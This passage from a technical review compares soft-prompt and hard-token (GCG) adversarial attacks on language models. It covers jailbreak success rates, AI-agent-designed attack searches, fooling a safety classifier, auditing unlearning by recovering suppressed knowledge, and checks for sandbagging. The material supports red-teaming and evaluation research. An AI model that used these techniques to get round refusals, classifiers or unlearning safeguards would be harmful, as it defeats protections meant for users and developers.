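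The three models rank in the same order under both attacks, with Qwen2.5-3B the easiest to break and Qwen3-4B the hardest. If the rankings also matched across many more models, soft prompts could quickly show which models are more vulnerable to text attacks. But two unrelated rankings of three models have a one-in-six chance of agreeing.

### Working text that searches missed

Testing a token search on cases where a good string is known to exist can separate the two explanations. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) did this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They used brute force to find inputs that produced the unwanted output, then tried the best token searches of the time on the same cases. The searches often failed, and the researchers concluded that the failure of such attacks doesn't prove that a model is robust.

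Carlini and colleagues had much more success with models that accept images. These models convert an image into vectors and process them together with the text embeddings. The attacker can change each pixel by a small amount and follow the gradient, as with a soft prompt. Slightly altered images could make the models produce arbitrary unwanted text. The researchers conjectured that better text attacks might achieve the same control. Zou and colleagues published GCG the following month.

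GCG's own results suggest that it also fails on many requests for which a working string exists. When Zou and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each request to Llama 2, they succeeded 56% of the time, but their universal suffix for the same model worked on 84% of requests not used to find it. A per-request search of the same length could have found that suffix too, so if the requests were similar, an ideal search would have succeeded at least 84% of the time. The shortfall could come from the search or from the target loss, since the string that makes the target opening most probable may not be the one that gets a full answer.

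Schwinn and colleagues also used a soft prompt to find working text. They optimised a universal soft prompt for Llama 2 on half of the HarmBench requests, then used it to get the model to write attack prompts in ordinary text, 200 for each request in the other half. The success rate was 43.6%. Without the soft prompt it was 0%, because the model generally declined to write the attack prompts. They also tried to convert a soft prompt directly into words by replacing each vector with its nearest token, but this failed.

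### Better searches with the same compute

The best evidence that hard-token searches have been weak comes from *Claudini* (2026), in which AI coding agents designed new attack algorithms. The agents had the code and results of 33 earlier methods. An agent would propose a new search, write the code, test it on a fixed compute budget and use the result to plan the next attempt.

The main test was to force a model to produce ten random tokens with a 15-token suffix. Random targets make this purely a test of search, because no method can benefit from knowing how refusals work. The losses below are for targets the agents hadn't seen, and lower is better. "Tuned" means a separate program had tried 100 times to find better settings for the method, using Qwen2.5-7B.

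| Search | Average over five models | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 11.21 | 11.98 | 10.86 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 5.32 | 3.05 |
| I-GCG, tuned (best earlier method) | 2.51 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Agent-designed search (v82) | 1.85 | 0.27 | 4.49 |

Every method in the table used the same amount of computation and searched for strings of the same length, under the same token constraint. Average loss still fell from 4.43 to 1.85. Almost half of that improvement came from tuning GCG's settings without changing the algorithm. PEZ still did far worse than GCG, even though their budgets were equal here, unlike in the tests by Zou and colleagues.

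The agent-designed search in the table descends from a method that, like Soft-GCG, searches mixtures of tokens. Most of the agents' progress came from combining earlier methods and adjusting their settings, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm.

The gains also don't extend to every model. On Llama-2-7B, the agent-designed search did slightly worse than ordinary GCG, and tuned GCG had the lowest loss. Many comparisons between soft and hard attacks use a version of Llama 2, and for that model *Claudini* offers little evidence that a better general search would have closed the gap.

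One agent, running on GPT-5.5, found a shortcut. A 15-token suffix has room for the ten target tokens, so the search can start from a string that already contains the target. On Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an average loss of 0.04. The researchers left it out of the main comparison because it wasn't a better search algorithm, but it gives a useful bound. The target loss can't be negative, so for suffixes of this length

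$$0 \;\le\; \inf_{\text{vectors}} \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \min_{\text{tokens}} \mathcal{L} \;\le\; 0.04$$

on average. Soft prompts can therefore improve on the best token strings by at most 0.04. GCG's loss on the same model was 7.62, so nearly all of it came from the search. The argument works because the attacker already knows the text that the model should produce and can put it in the suffix. An attacker who wants an answer they don't know can't do this, so the cost of using tokens could be larger there.

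A second experiment used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attacks added 30 tokens to harmful messages to make the model classify them as safe. On 40 messages that the agents hadn't seen, the best earlier method succeeded 47.5% of the time, and the best agent-designed search succeeded 80% of the time. The best earlier method therefore missed a working string of the same length for at least 13 of the 40 messages. *Claudini* didn't run soft-prompt attacks, so we don't know whether they would have succeeded on the eight messages where the best agent-designed search failed.

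### A closer match: making a model answer in German

Akar tested soft and hard suffixes with the same loss, length and questions. The loss measures the distance between the model's activations and a set of target activations. To make the target, Akar computed a steering vector, the average difference between the model's activations on German and English text. Akar multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it, at four layers, to the activations at the chat-template tokens just before the reply. If $t_{\ell,p}$ is the resulting target at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $a_{\ell,p}(x \,\|\, s)$ is the model's own activation after question $x$ and suffix $s$, the loss is

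$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} \lVert a_{\ell,p}(x \,\|\, s) - t_{\ell,p} \rVert^2.$$

The hard-token attack searched for 20 tokens with GCG, and the soft-prompt attack optimised 20 vectors with Adam. Each of 30 English questions got its own suffix. An answer counted as a success if a language detector identified it as German and it wasn't just repetition.

| Model | Strength | Soft suffix | Hard suffix |
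|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 96.7% (29 of 30) | 53.3% (16 of 30) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 93.3% (28 of 30) | 80.0% (24 of 30) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 93.3% (28 of 30) | 86.7% (26 of 30) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 70.0% (21 of 30) | 96.7% (29 of 30) |

At strength 1.0, the soft suffixes did better on both models. At strength 2.0, the gap on Gemma was only two questions, and on Qwen the hard suffixes did better by eight. Akar reports that soft suffixes still reached lower losses than any hard suffix, so they matched the target activations more closely, but on Qwen at strength 2.0 they produced fewer German answers.

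Akar's explanation is that many of the soft suffixes on Qwen produced empty replies, probably because the steering vector at strength 2.0 pushed the activations to extreme values. If so, the hard suffixes may have worked better because they couldn't match a bad target as closely. Adding the vector directly to Qwen's activations should then also produce empty replies, but Akar reports that check only for Gemma, where the vector alone produced German answers 90% of the time. The hard and soft suffixes on Gemma were both within four points of that rate, so there was little room for a gap between them at strength 2.0.

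With only 30 questions, chance could easily explain the differences of two and four questions. Chance is unlikely to explain the 13-question gap on Gemma or the reversal on Qwen, which have two-sided $p$-values of about 0.0002 and 0.01 on Fisher's exact test. But this test doesn't account for randomness in the search. When Akar repeated Gemma's hard-token search at strength 1.0 with more precise arithmetic, success rose from 53.3% to 70.0%, which Akar considers within the normal variation between runs. The soft suffix would still be ahead by about 27 points, but the original 43-point gap may be an overestimate.

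The soft-prompt attack also ran for 150 steps and the hard-token attack for 250. Counting forward passes as before, the hard-token attack used roughly 300 to 400 times as much computation, so the gap at strength 1.0 can't come from giving the soft-prompt attack more.

Choosing the better strength for each attack and model almost removes the gap. The soft suffixes would then succeed on 57 of 60 attempts and the hard ones on 55. This estimate is somewhat optimistic for both attacks, because the same questions are used to choose the strength and to measure success. But it suggests that for a behaviour as simple as answering in German, a 20-token string can work almost as well as 20 free vectors.

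On Gemma, changing the loss affected the hard-token attack more than replacing tokens with free vectors did at either strength. Akar also ran GCG in the usual way, with a German sentence meaning "Here is my answer in German" as the target. This succeeded 36.7% of the time on Gemma, compared with 86.7% when the same kind of search matched activations at strength 2.0. On Qwen, the rates were 83.3% and 96.7%. Akar tried only one target sentence, and another might have worked better.

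Akar tested soft suffixes only on the German task, so we can't compare soft and hard-token attacks as closely on refusals. The hard-token search for refusals clearly hadn't finished after 250 steps on at least one model. Doubling the steps raised success from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma.

### Avoiding a refusal and giving a harmful answer

Deciding whether an answer is in German is fairly easy, although Akar notes that the detector can misclassify short German answers that contain English names. Deciding whether an attack on refusals has worked is much harder. Akar scored the same replies in two ways, by checking for stock refusal phrases and with the HarmBench classifier. The results for Gemma-2-2B, on 22 harmful requests, were:

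| Hard-token attack | No refusal phrase | Harmful answer, according to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with an affirmative target | 36.4% | 13.6% |
| Suffix that matches the target activations | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| Suffix that matches only the steering direction | 100% | 4.5% |

The attack in the bottom row ranks first at removing refusal phrases and last by the classifier's count of harmful answers. Its suffixes removed the refusal phrases from all 22 replies, but the classifier counted only one (4.5%) as a harmful answer. With no suffix, the classifier counted between 4.5% and 13.6% of replies as harmful answers, depending on the model. By this stricter measure, the attack's result was therefore indistinguishable from running no attack.

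Empty replies, like nonsense, can pass the phrase test. If Akar had judged the German experiment only by the absence of an English refusal, Qwen's empty replies would have counted as successes, and the reversal at strength 2.0 could have gone unnoticed.

Errors like these can distort a comparison between soft and hard attacks, because the two may fail in different ways. A soft prompt can push the model into states that no ordinary text produces, where it may stop writing or repeat itself. A failed hard-token attack may more often end with the model refusing in its usual words. The phrase test would then count many of the soft-prompt failures as successes, but few of the hard-token failures. Nobody has measured how often this happens in the experiments described here. Schwinn and colleagues used the phrase test in their preprint, but their switch to the HarmBench classifier removes much of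 this concern.

A stricter classifier still depends on its definition of harm and on the replies used to train it. Akar rescored the outputs of an earlier attack with the HarmBench classifier and got much lower success rates than the original paper reported. Akar also considered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, but their safety classifiers made it hard to get scores from them.

Schwinn and colleagues added two measures of the replies. One was perplexity, which they used to check whether the soft prompts had damaged the model's ability to write. On every model, replies under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary replies, which is consistent with fluent text. But repetitive text can also have low perplexity, and they found that starting a soft prompt from one repeated character often made the model repeat that character. They recommend looking for replies with both low perplexity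 and a high score from a toxic-language classifier.

Toxicity scores rose significantly on Llama 2 and Mistral but not on Vicuna, even though the cumulative success rate was 100% on all three. One possible reason is that Vicuna refuses less often to begin with, so the attack had less to change. Another is that toxicity scores don't measure compliance. Polite instructions for something dangerous may score low, and an insult that ignores the request may score high.

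Schwinn and colleagues also found more toxic replies at lower values of the target loss on Llama 2, which suggests that the loss is at least a rough guide to whether an attack is working. However, they plotted the number of toxic replies in each range of loss, not the proportion, so there could be more toxic replies at low loss only because more attacks ended there.

None of these measures checks whether the answer is correct. Schwinn and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work and attack research in general, and say they didn't test whether aiming for an affirmative opening makes a model invent more of what follows. A model that has written "Sure, here is how" may continue with confident instructions that don't work, and the HarmBench classifier could still count the reply as a success.

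## Using soft prompts to test for hidden knowledge and abilities

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model because it is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Retraining the model from scratch without the relevant data is expensive, so they usually use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove only that knowledge. An unlearned model stops answering questions on the subject, but the training may have only suppressed the answers while leaving them in the weights.

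An auditor can test for this by searching for an input that brings the answers back. A soft prompt suits the task because it takes little computation to find and leaves the weights unchanged. If the model then answers correctly, and the answer came from neither the soft prompt nor a lucky guess, the knowledge was only hidden. It is hard to rule out the soft prompt as the source.

### Recovering Harry Potter

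Schwinn and colleagues audited a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather, and counted a reply as correct if it contained the right keyword. The ordinary Llama 2 answered 19 of the 55 correctly (34.5%), and the fine-tuned version answered two (3.6%).

They then optimised soft prompts towards openings that didn't contain the answer. For the question about Harry's two best friends, the target was "Certainly, Harry's two best friends are", and the model went on to name Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. The shares of questions with at least one correct reply during the optimisation were:

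| Soft prompt | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate one for each question | 20.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Universal | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |

Using 20 vectors for a single question gave the worst results, a decline that Schwinn and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the target opening. If the vectors had been carrying answers into the model, this setup should have done best, because it had the most room to store them.

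They also produced text from the model's intermediate layers, where traces of an answer might remain even if the last layer suppresses it. This raised the best result to 30.9%, or 17 questions. Two earlier methods that search the intermediate layers without a soft prompt found 7.2% and 9.0%.

The 30.9% isn't comparable with the ordinary model's 34.5%, because the ordinary model gave one reply per question, while the attack had up to 100 attempts, one after each optimisation step. Running the same attack on the ordinary model would have shown how much the unlearning had removed.

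Repeated sampling was a strong attack even without a soft prompt. Schwinn and colleagues asked the unlearned model each question 100 times at a temperature of 2, which makes less likely tokens more common. The model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly at least once, slightly more than the best soft prompt achieved through the last layer alone. Only 3.6% of the sampled replies were correct, compared with 9.7% of replies from soft prompts that had triggered the target opening. Together, sampling and soft prompts recovered correct answers to 38.2% of the questions.

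The sampling result depends on the temperature, which the researchers chose using the same questions. The rate was 23.6% at a temperature of 1 and 9.1% at 10. A model that produces 100 varied replies may also name the right character by chance.

For a second audit, Schwinn and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the whole set, then used two unlearning methods to remove 1% of it. They trained every soft prompt to elicit the words "Sure, the answer is". Without an attack, the models' replies had ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap, of 0.28 and 0.26 for the two methods. Soft prompts raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54.

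Word overlap is weaker evidence than a correct name. If unlearning had damaged the model's writing, a soft prompt that restored complete sentences on the right topic would raise the overlap score even if every fact in them was wrong.

### Putting the answer into the vector

The main objection to these audits is that a soft prompt can carry information into the model. Experiments by Fort and by Kuratov and colleagues showed that one vector can make a model output a long text it was never trained on. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects audits of unlearning.

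They used TOFU's questions about invented authors to compare three kinds of model: the original Llama 2, which had never seen these authors; a copy fine-tuned on them; and fine-tuned copies that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods. For each question, they optimised a soft prompt for up to 3,000 steps to make the model produce the correct answer. If this failed, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. If the audit measures knowledge, it should need more soft tokens for a model that doesn't know the answer.

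The original model needed 3.07 soft tokens on average, the fine-tuned one 2.95, and the unlearned ones between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. Results on Llama 3 were similar, but it came out after TOFU, so its training data may have included TOFU. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack brings out the answer whether or not the model ever learned it.

They also made Llama models produce strings of random characters, which no training set is likely to contain. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, longer than any text in TOFU, and ten were enough for over 400. They drew each character from 94 possibilities, so each carries about 6.6 bits and 150 characters carry about 980. This is well below the roughly 4,900 bits that Kuratov and colleagues measured as the capacity of one vector in Llama-3.1-8B.

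The capacity figures may also explain why the number of soft tokens distinguished the models so poorly. Suppose an answer contains 120 bits of surprise for a model that never saw it and 20 bits for a model that did. One vector can supply far more than either amount. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer on every model. A finer measure, such as the number of steps needed, might detect a difference. The variation between questions was also about as large as the averages, so a small difference between models could have gone unnoticed.

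Chen and colleagues' finding invalidates an audit that trains the soft prompt on the answer. But they didn't test targets that leave the answer out, as those used by Schwinn and colleagues did.

### Telling recovery from injection

An invented example illustrates what each design can establish. One model learned that the fictional poet Ilse Varn was born in Lisbon, and then went through unlearning. A control model is identical except that it never saw this fact. The auditor asks both models where Ilse Varn was born.

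In one audit, the soft prompt is optimised to produce the sentence "Ilse Varn was born in Lisbon". The loss falls almost to zero on both the unlearned model and the control model, and both write the sentence. This doesn't show whether either model knew the fact, because the optimiser was given the answer and could encode it in the vector. The auditor can check this by repeating the search with "Porto" as the target. If the unlearned model can be made to write "Porto" just as easily, the fact that it wrote "Lisbon" is not evidence of memory. If "Lisbon" consistently takes far fewer optimisation steps than false answers do, and the control model shows no such difference, the audit provides some evidence that the unlearned model retained the fact.

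In the other audit, the target is "Sure, the answer is", and the auditor reads what the model writes next. The optimiser never has access to the word "Lisbon", so the result is informative:

| Unlearned model | Control model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Other cities | The unlearned model's weights still contain the fact |
| Lisbon | Lisbon | A guess, or the question gives the answer away |
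| Other cities | Other cities | The audit found nothing |

The last result could mean that the fact is gone or that the soft prompt is too weak to bring it out. Running the same audit on the original model, before unlearning, helps to tell which. If the soft prompt fails there too, the audit couldn't have detected the fact after unlearning, even if it was still there.

Both models also need the same number of tries, because each extra try is another chance to guess correctly. A model that picks at random among 50 cities names the right one at least once in 100 independent tries about 87% of the time. An auditor who counted one correct reply in 100 as success would therefore appear to recover most birthplaces from a model that had never seen them. The comparison should also cover many facts, because one question is weak evidence.

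Testing on held-out questions is another safeguard. The auditor trains one universal soft prompt on some questions and tests it on others, whose answers the prompt could not have stored. This works only if the answers in the two sets don't overlap. The Harry Potter set includes the questions "Who are Harry's two best friends?" and "What is Hermione's last name?", and a full answer to the first contains the answer to the second. If the training targets had included answers, training on the first question would have leaked the answer to the second.

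Schwinn and colleagues optimised a single soft token on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, using targets that left out the answers, and tested it on the rest. With this token, the model correctly answered 23.8% of the held-out questions, or 28.6% with the intermediate layers. The same kind of test on TOFU gave a ROUGE-1 score of up to 0.52.

They lacked a control model that had not been trained on the facts. Such a model would be hard to find for Harry Potter, because almost any model trained on web text has been trained on material about the books. For TOFU, they could easily have used Llama 2 before fine-tuning, which had not been trained on the invented authors. Chen and colleagues did use that control, but their targets contained the answers. Neither paper combines answer-free targets with such a control, so the evidence that soft prompts recover hidden knowledge is good for Harry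 Potter and less certain for TOFU.

The lack of a control matters more in another experiment by Schwinn and colleagues, an attempt to extract the text of the first Harry Potter book from Llama-3-8B. They trained a universal soft prompt on 527 pairs of sentences from the book to make the model predict the second sentence from the first. On 100 other pairs, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.22. Because the soft prompt was trained on the book's own sentences, it could have learned the book's style and the names of its characters. Repeating the experiment on a novel that the model hadn't seen would show how much of the gain came from the model's memory of the book.

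### How much prompting an ability needs

Soft prompts can also test for abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, that a model doesn't show by default. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes measuring how many soft tokens it takes to bring an ability out. Let $L(M, D, n)$ be the loss of model $M$ on task data $D$ with an optimised soft prompt of $n$ tokens. The "conditional distance" to a chosen level of performance $T$ is

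$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\,n : L(M, D, n) \le T\,\}.$$

An ability that one soft token can bring out is close to the model's normal behaviour, and one that takes hundreds is distant. None of Nordby's tasks had an obvious threshold, so the experiments mostly look for the length beyond which more soft tokens barely reduce the loss. The losses below are for small Pythia models, on data that played no part in the optimisation:

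| Task | Model | No soft prompt | 1 token | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue ordinary text | Pythia-410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat a nine-token phrase | Pythia-410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| Skip ahead eight tokens | Pythia-410M | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path across a grid | Pythia-410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
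| Predict chess moves | Pythia-160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Soft prompts didn't improve the model's performance on ordinary text, the task it was trained on. Nordby treats this as a check for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. A large improvement would have been a warning sign.

The repetition task combines elicitation and injection. The soft prompt had to supply the phrase "the great and terrible meowster jones", but the model already had the mechanism for repeating text. An auditor could therefore treat success as evidence that the model can repeat text, but not that it had memorised the phrase.

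On chess, the loss was still falling slightly at 1,024 soft tokens, where it reached 0.91, but the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the models had no real chess ability and that the soft prompts repurposed scattered machinery to improve surface features, such as the format of a move. A falling loss alone therefore doesn't show that an ability was present.

A soft prompt can sometimes create a simple ability that training did not. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could make an untrained Transformer predict coin flips almost perfectly. Testing soft prompts on a model with random weights would therefore be a useful control, but Nordby doesn't report one. The coin result may not extend to chess or mazes, and the limits on prefixes that Petrov and colleagues found suggest that harder tasks depend on what the model has learned.

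In a test closer to an attack, Nordby used soft prompts to try to reverse chat training in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Without soft prompts, the chat version's loss on ordinary web text was 0.0245 higher than the original version's. Adding 64 soft tokens to each model cut the difference to 0.0087, a reduction of about two thirds. The chat version still produced far more dialogue than the original.

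Conditional distance is hard to compare between models. A soft token in Pythia-410M has twice as many numbers as one in Pythia-70M, so part of the apparent advantage of larger models may come from larger soft tokens. Most training runs also stopped before the loss had settled, because computing power was limited. On the grid task, 64 soft tokens did worse than 16. If the model can ignore the extra tokens, this result must be due to a failure of the search.

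Nordby argues that a model can't hide its abilities from soft prompts, because gradient descent created those abilities and the gradient gives the optimiser direct access to the model's internals. This seems too strong, because training changes the weights while a soft prompt changes only the input. An ability that depends on an exact password might also leave almost no gradient for the optimiser to follow.

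### Whether one attack predicts another

An auditor could use soft prompts to predict how a model will respond to future text attacks if the two kinds of attack succeed on the same models. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. They measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

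They compared five text attacks with six "tampering" attacks, which change the model's internal vectors or weights. One of the six makes changes of limited size to the embeddings of a fixed sentence placed before every question. Another makes similar changes at the fifth layer. The rest either remove 15% of the weights or fine-tune the model briefly. Every attack had to work on all questions at once, so that success would reflect what the model knew rather than answers supplied by the attack.

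Across the 65 models, the embedding attack tended to succeed where the best text attack did, as did attacking the fifth layer, removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text. Fine-tuning on biology papers was less useful for ranking models, but it gave a cautious upper estimate of the best text attack's success. The better of two such fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also tried a private text attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models, but the embedding attack predicted its success only weakly.

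The tampering attacks differed from one another more than the text attacks did. Correlations between success rates ranged from 0.78 to 0.97 for the text attacks, but were more varied and generally lower for the tampering attacks. The two main kinds of fine-tuning were less similar to each other than text attacks were to fifth-layer attacks. Even so, three factors explained 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses. Predictions of the worst text attack also improved when the researchers used tampering attacks alongside text attacks. With four predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

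These results are less general than the number of models suggests, because all 65 descend from the same model and 64 of them are eight snapshots from each of eight unlearning runs. A separate experiment on nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, found no clear correlation between tampering and text attacks. *Claudini* and the other attack comparisons cover too few models to show how general the results are. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that applies common measures to many tampering attacks and defences, should make larger comparisons easier.

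### Auditing with real tokens

A string of real tokens can hold much less of the answer than a soft prompt can. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contain about 300 bits, while a random string of 150 characters contains about 980, so most such strings can't be produced by any 20-token suffix. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a single soft token was enough to produce random strings of that length. If a short suffix makes a model recite a long passage that would carry thousands of bits of surprise for a model that hadn't learned it, the weights almost certainly supplied most of the text.

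This protection disappears for short facts. Picking one of 50 cities takes less than six bits, and a suffix can include the name, as one agent's shortcut did in *Claudini*. The auditor can search the suffix for the answer, which isn't possible with a vector. But a garbled string might hint at the answer without spelling it out, so answer-free targets and a control model are still necessary.

Chen and colleagues suggest that hard-token attacks might suit auditing better because they are weaker. They also point out that these attacks usually force only the opening of a reply, which may not be enough to recover a particular passage.

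The weakness of hard-token attacks makes their failures hard to interpret. Che and colleagues give test scores for the best version from each unlearning method. The original model scored 70%. Four of the eight methods show the range:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
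| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought back most of the knowledge that Representation Rerouting was meant to remove. An auditor using only the text attacks would have concluded that nearly all of it was gone. The model trained with Tamper Attack Resistance resisted tampering better, but it had also lost much of its ability to write fluently.

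Fine-tuning can also inject knowledge, and some of the fine-tuning attacks used the kind of biology papers the models were supposed to forget. But a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless texts could hardly have taught the models the hazardous facts, so that knowledge must have been in the models already.

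The text attacks might have done better with more computation. Che and colleagues appear to have run GCG for only 10 to 50 steps, based on their count of forward and backward passes, compared with the 500 steps that Zou and colleagues used. The embedding attack that Che and colleagues ran used 600 forward and 600 backward passes, which is less computation than even their shortest GCG run.

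## Which systems each attack can reach

An attacker can send a token string to any model that accepts text, because the model looks up its own embeddings for the text. A soft prompt works only in the embedding space of the model used to find it.

### Why vectors stay with their model

The most obvious obstacle to moving a soft prompt between models is embedding length. A soft token for Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers and one for Gemma 3 4B has 2,560, so neither model can accept the other's. Models with embeddings of equal length can still differ in scale, so a vector of ordinary magnitude in one may be far too large or small in another. They also use different directions for the same words, because training starts from random numbers and nothing pushes separate models towards the same coordinates.

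The example with tokens R, P and Q shows why direction matters. Suppose someone copies that model and swaps the two coordinates in both the embeddings and the loss. The copy behaves exactly like the original on every text, so Q has a loss of 1.00 in both. But Q's embedding is (1.4, 0.4) in the original and (0.4, 1.4) in the copy. If the attacker sends the copy the vector (1.4, 0.4) instead of the token Q, the loss is 25.

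An attacker can't simply optimise one soft prompt on several models, because gradients with respect to embeddings refer to different coordinates in each model and their sum has no useful meaning. Zou and colleagues point out that when models share a tokeniser, their token gradients all have one entry per vocabulary token, so GCG can add them up and search for a string that works on every model.

### Attempts to move soft prompts

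Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, measured what happens when someone copies the vectors unchanged. They trained five soft tokens for each of 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, on the older language models BERT and RoBERTa. They then used the vectors on another model with embeddings of the same length:

| Soft prompt from | Used on | Accuracy, copied vectors | Accuracy, written prompt | Accuracy, soft prompt trained on the receiving model |
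|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | 0.1% | 20.5% | 46.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 0.1% | 30.6% | 50.6% |
| BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | 6.3% | 23.6% | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-large | 0.5% | 32.2% | 52.0% |

Replacing each soft token with its nearest real token cut the accuracy of BERT-base's soft prompts on BERT-base itself from 50.6% to 12.9%. The resulting text scored between 10.8% and 12.0% on five other models. Most of the loss therefore came from converting the vectors to text, and very little from changing models. However, the scores might also be similar because the text contained little information about the task and the models were guessing common answers.

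Wu and colleagues' own method describes a soft token by its position relative to familiar words. It computes the cosine between the soft token $v$ and the embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_k$ of tokens that both models have,

$$r(v) = \big(\cos(v, a_1), \dots, \cos(v, a_k)\big),$$

and then searches the second model's space for a vector with a similar list of cosines. A last step rescales the new vectors to match the second model's embeddings. Wu and colleagues report that this works much better than earlier methods, and better still when it combines soft prompts from several models.

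One of those earlier methods trains a small network, called a projector, to convert vectors from one model into vectors for another. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used one to move soft prompts from RoBERTa to Google's much larger T5. After training on laptop reviews, the projector could also convert a soft prompt for film reviews, which then scored 89.3% on T5. A soft prompt trained directly on T5 scored 97.4%, and random vectors scored 49.0%. But on other kinds of tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the converted prompts did little better than random vectors, so the projector had not learned to translate between the two models' vector spaces in general.

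Both studies transferred soft prompts for harmless tasks between models, so they provide only indirect evidence about attacks. Transferring an attack this way would also let an attacker reach few additional systems. Su and colleagues trained their best projector with gradients from the receiving model, which an attacker could use to optimise a soft prompt on that model directly. Wu and colleagues' method needs the receiving model's embedding matrix. Both methods also need a way to feed vectors to the receiving model.

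A soft prompt found on one model may also work on a closely related one, such as a lightly fine-tuned copy, because light fine-tuning changes the embedding matrix very little.

### The first transfer claims for token strings

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. They ran GCG on two sizes of Vicuna, and in one run also on two sizes of a similar model, Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new harmful requests:

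| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Found on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The bottom row allows up to four tries per request, using three suffixes and a longer one that joins them. PaLM-2 also gave eight replies to each prompt, and one harmful reply was enough to count as a success. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna's training data came from conversations with ChatGPT.

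Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of a 500-step search and then fell, although the loss on the open models used in the search did not rise again. Zou and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to those open models.

### Later doubts

The most direct challenge came from Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the search three times on each of the same combinations of models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured success by how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful replies, as judged by a safety classifier from Meta. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. The test favored the attack because it used the same requests as the search.

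The developers of all three models trained them for safety on preferences, rewarding replies that people or other models judged better. The suffixes worked on some models that had learned only from example answers, such as MPT-7B-Chat. The suffixes failed to transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

The poor transfer was partly due to a weak search. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points, and a suffix that fails on the model it was optimised for is unlikely to work on others. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, though OpenAI could have changed either model since the original tests.

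In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five open models and tried each model's strings on the other four. With two tries per request, strings from other models worked on at most 1% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and 5% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, but on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna-7B. Success therefore depended much more on the model attacked than on the model used in the search. Strings found on Qwen even worked better on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model (27% to 28%) than strings found on DeepSeek itself (12% to 15%), so the search on DeepSeek had missed better strings.

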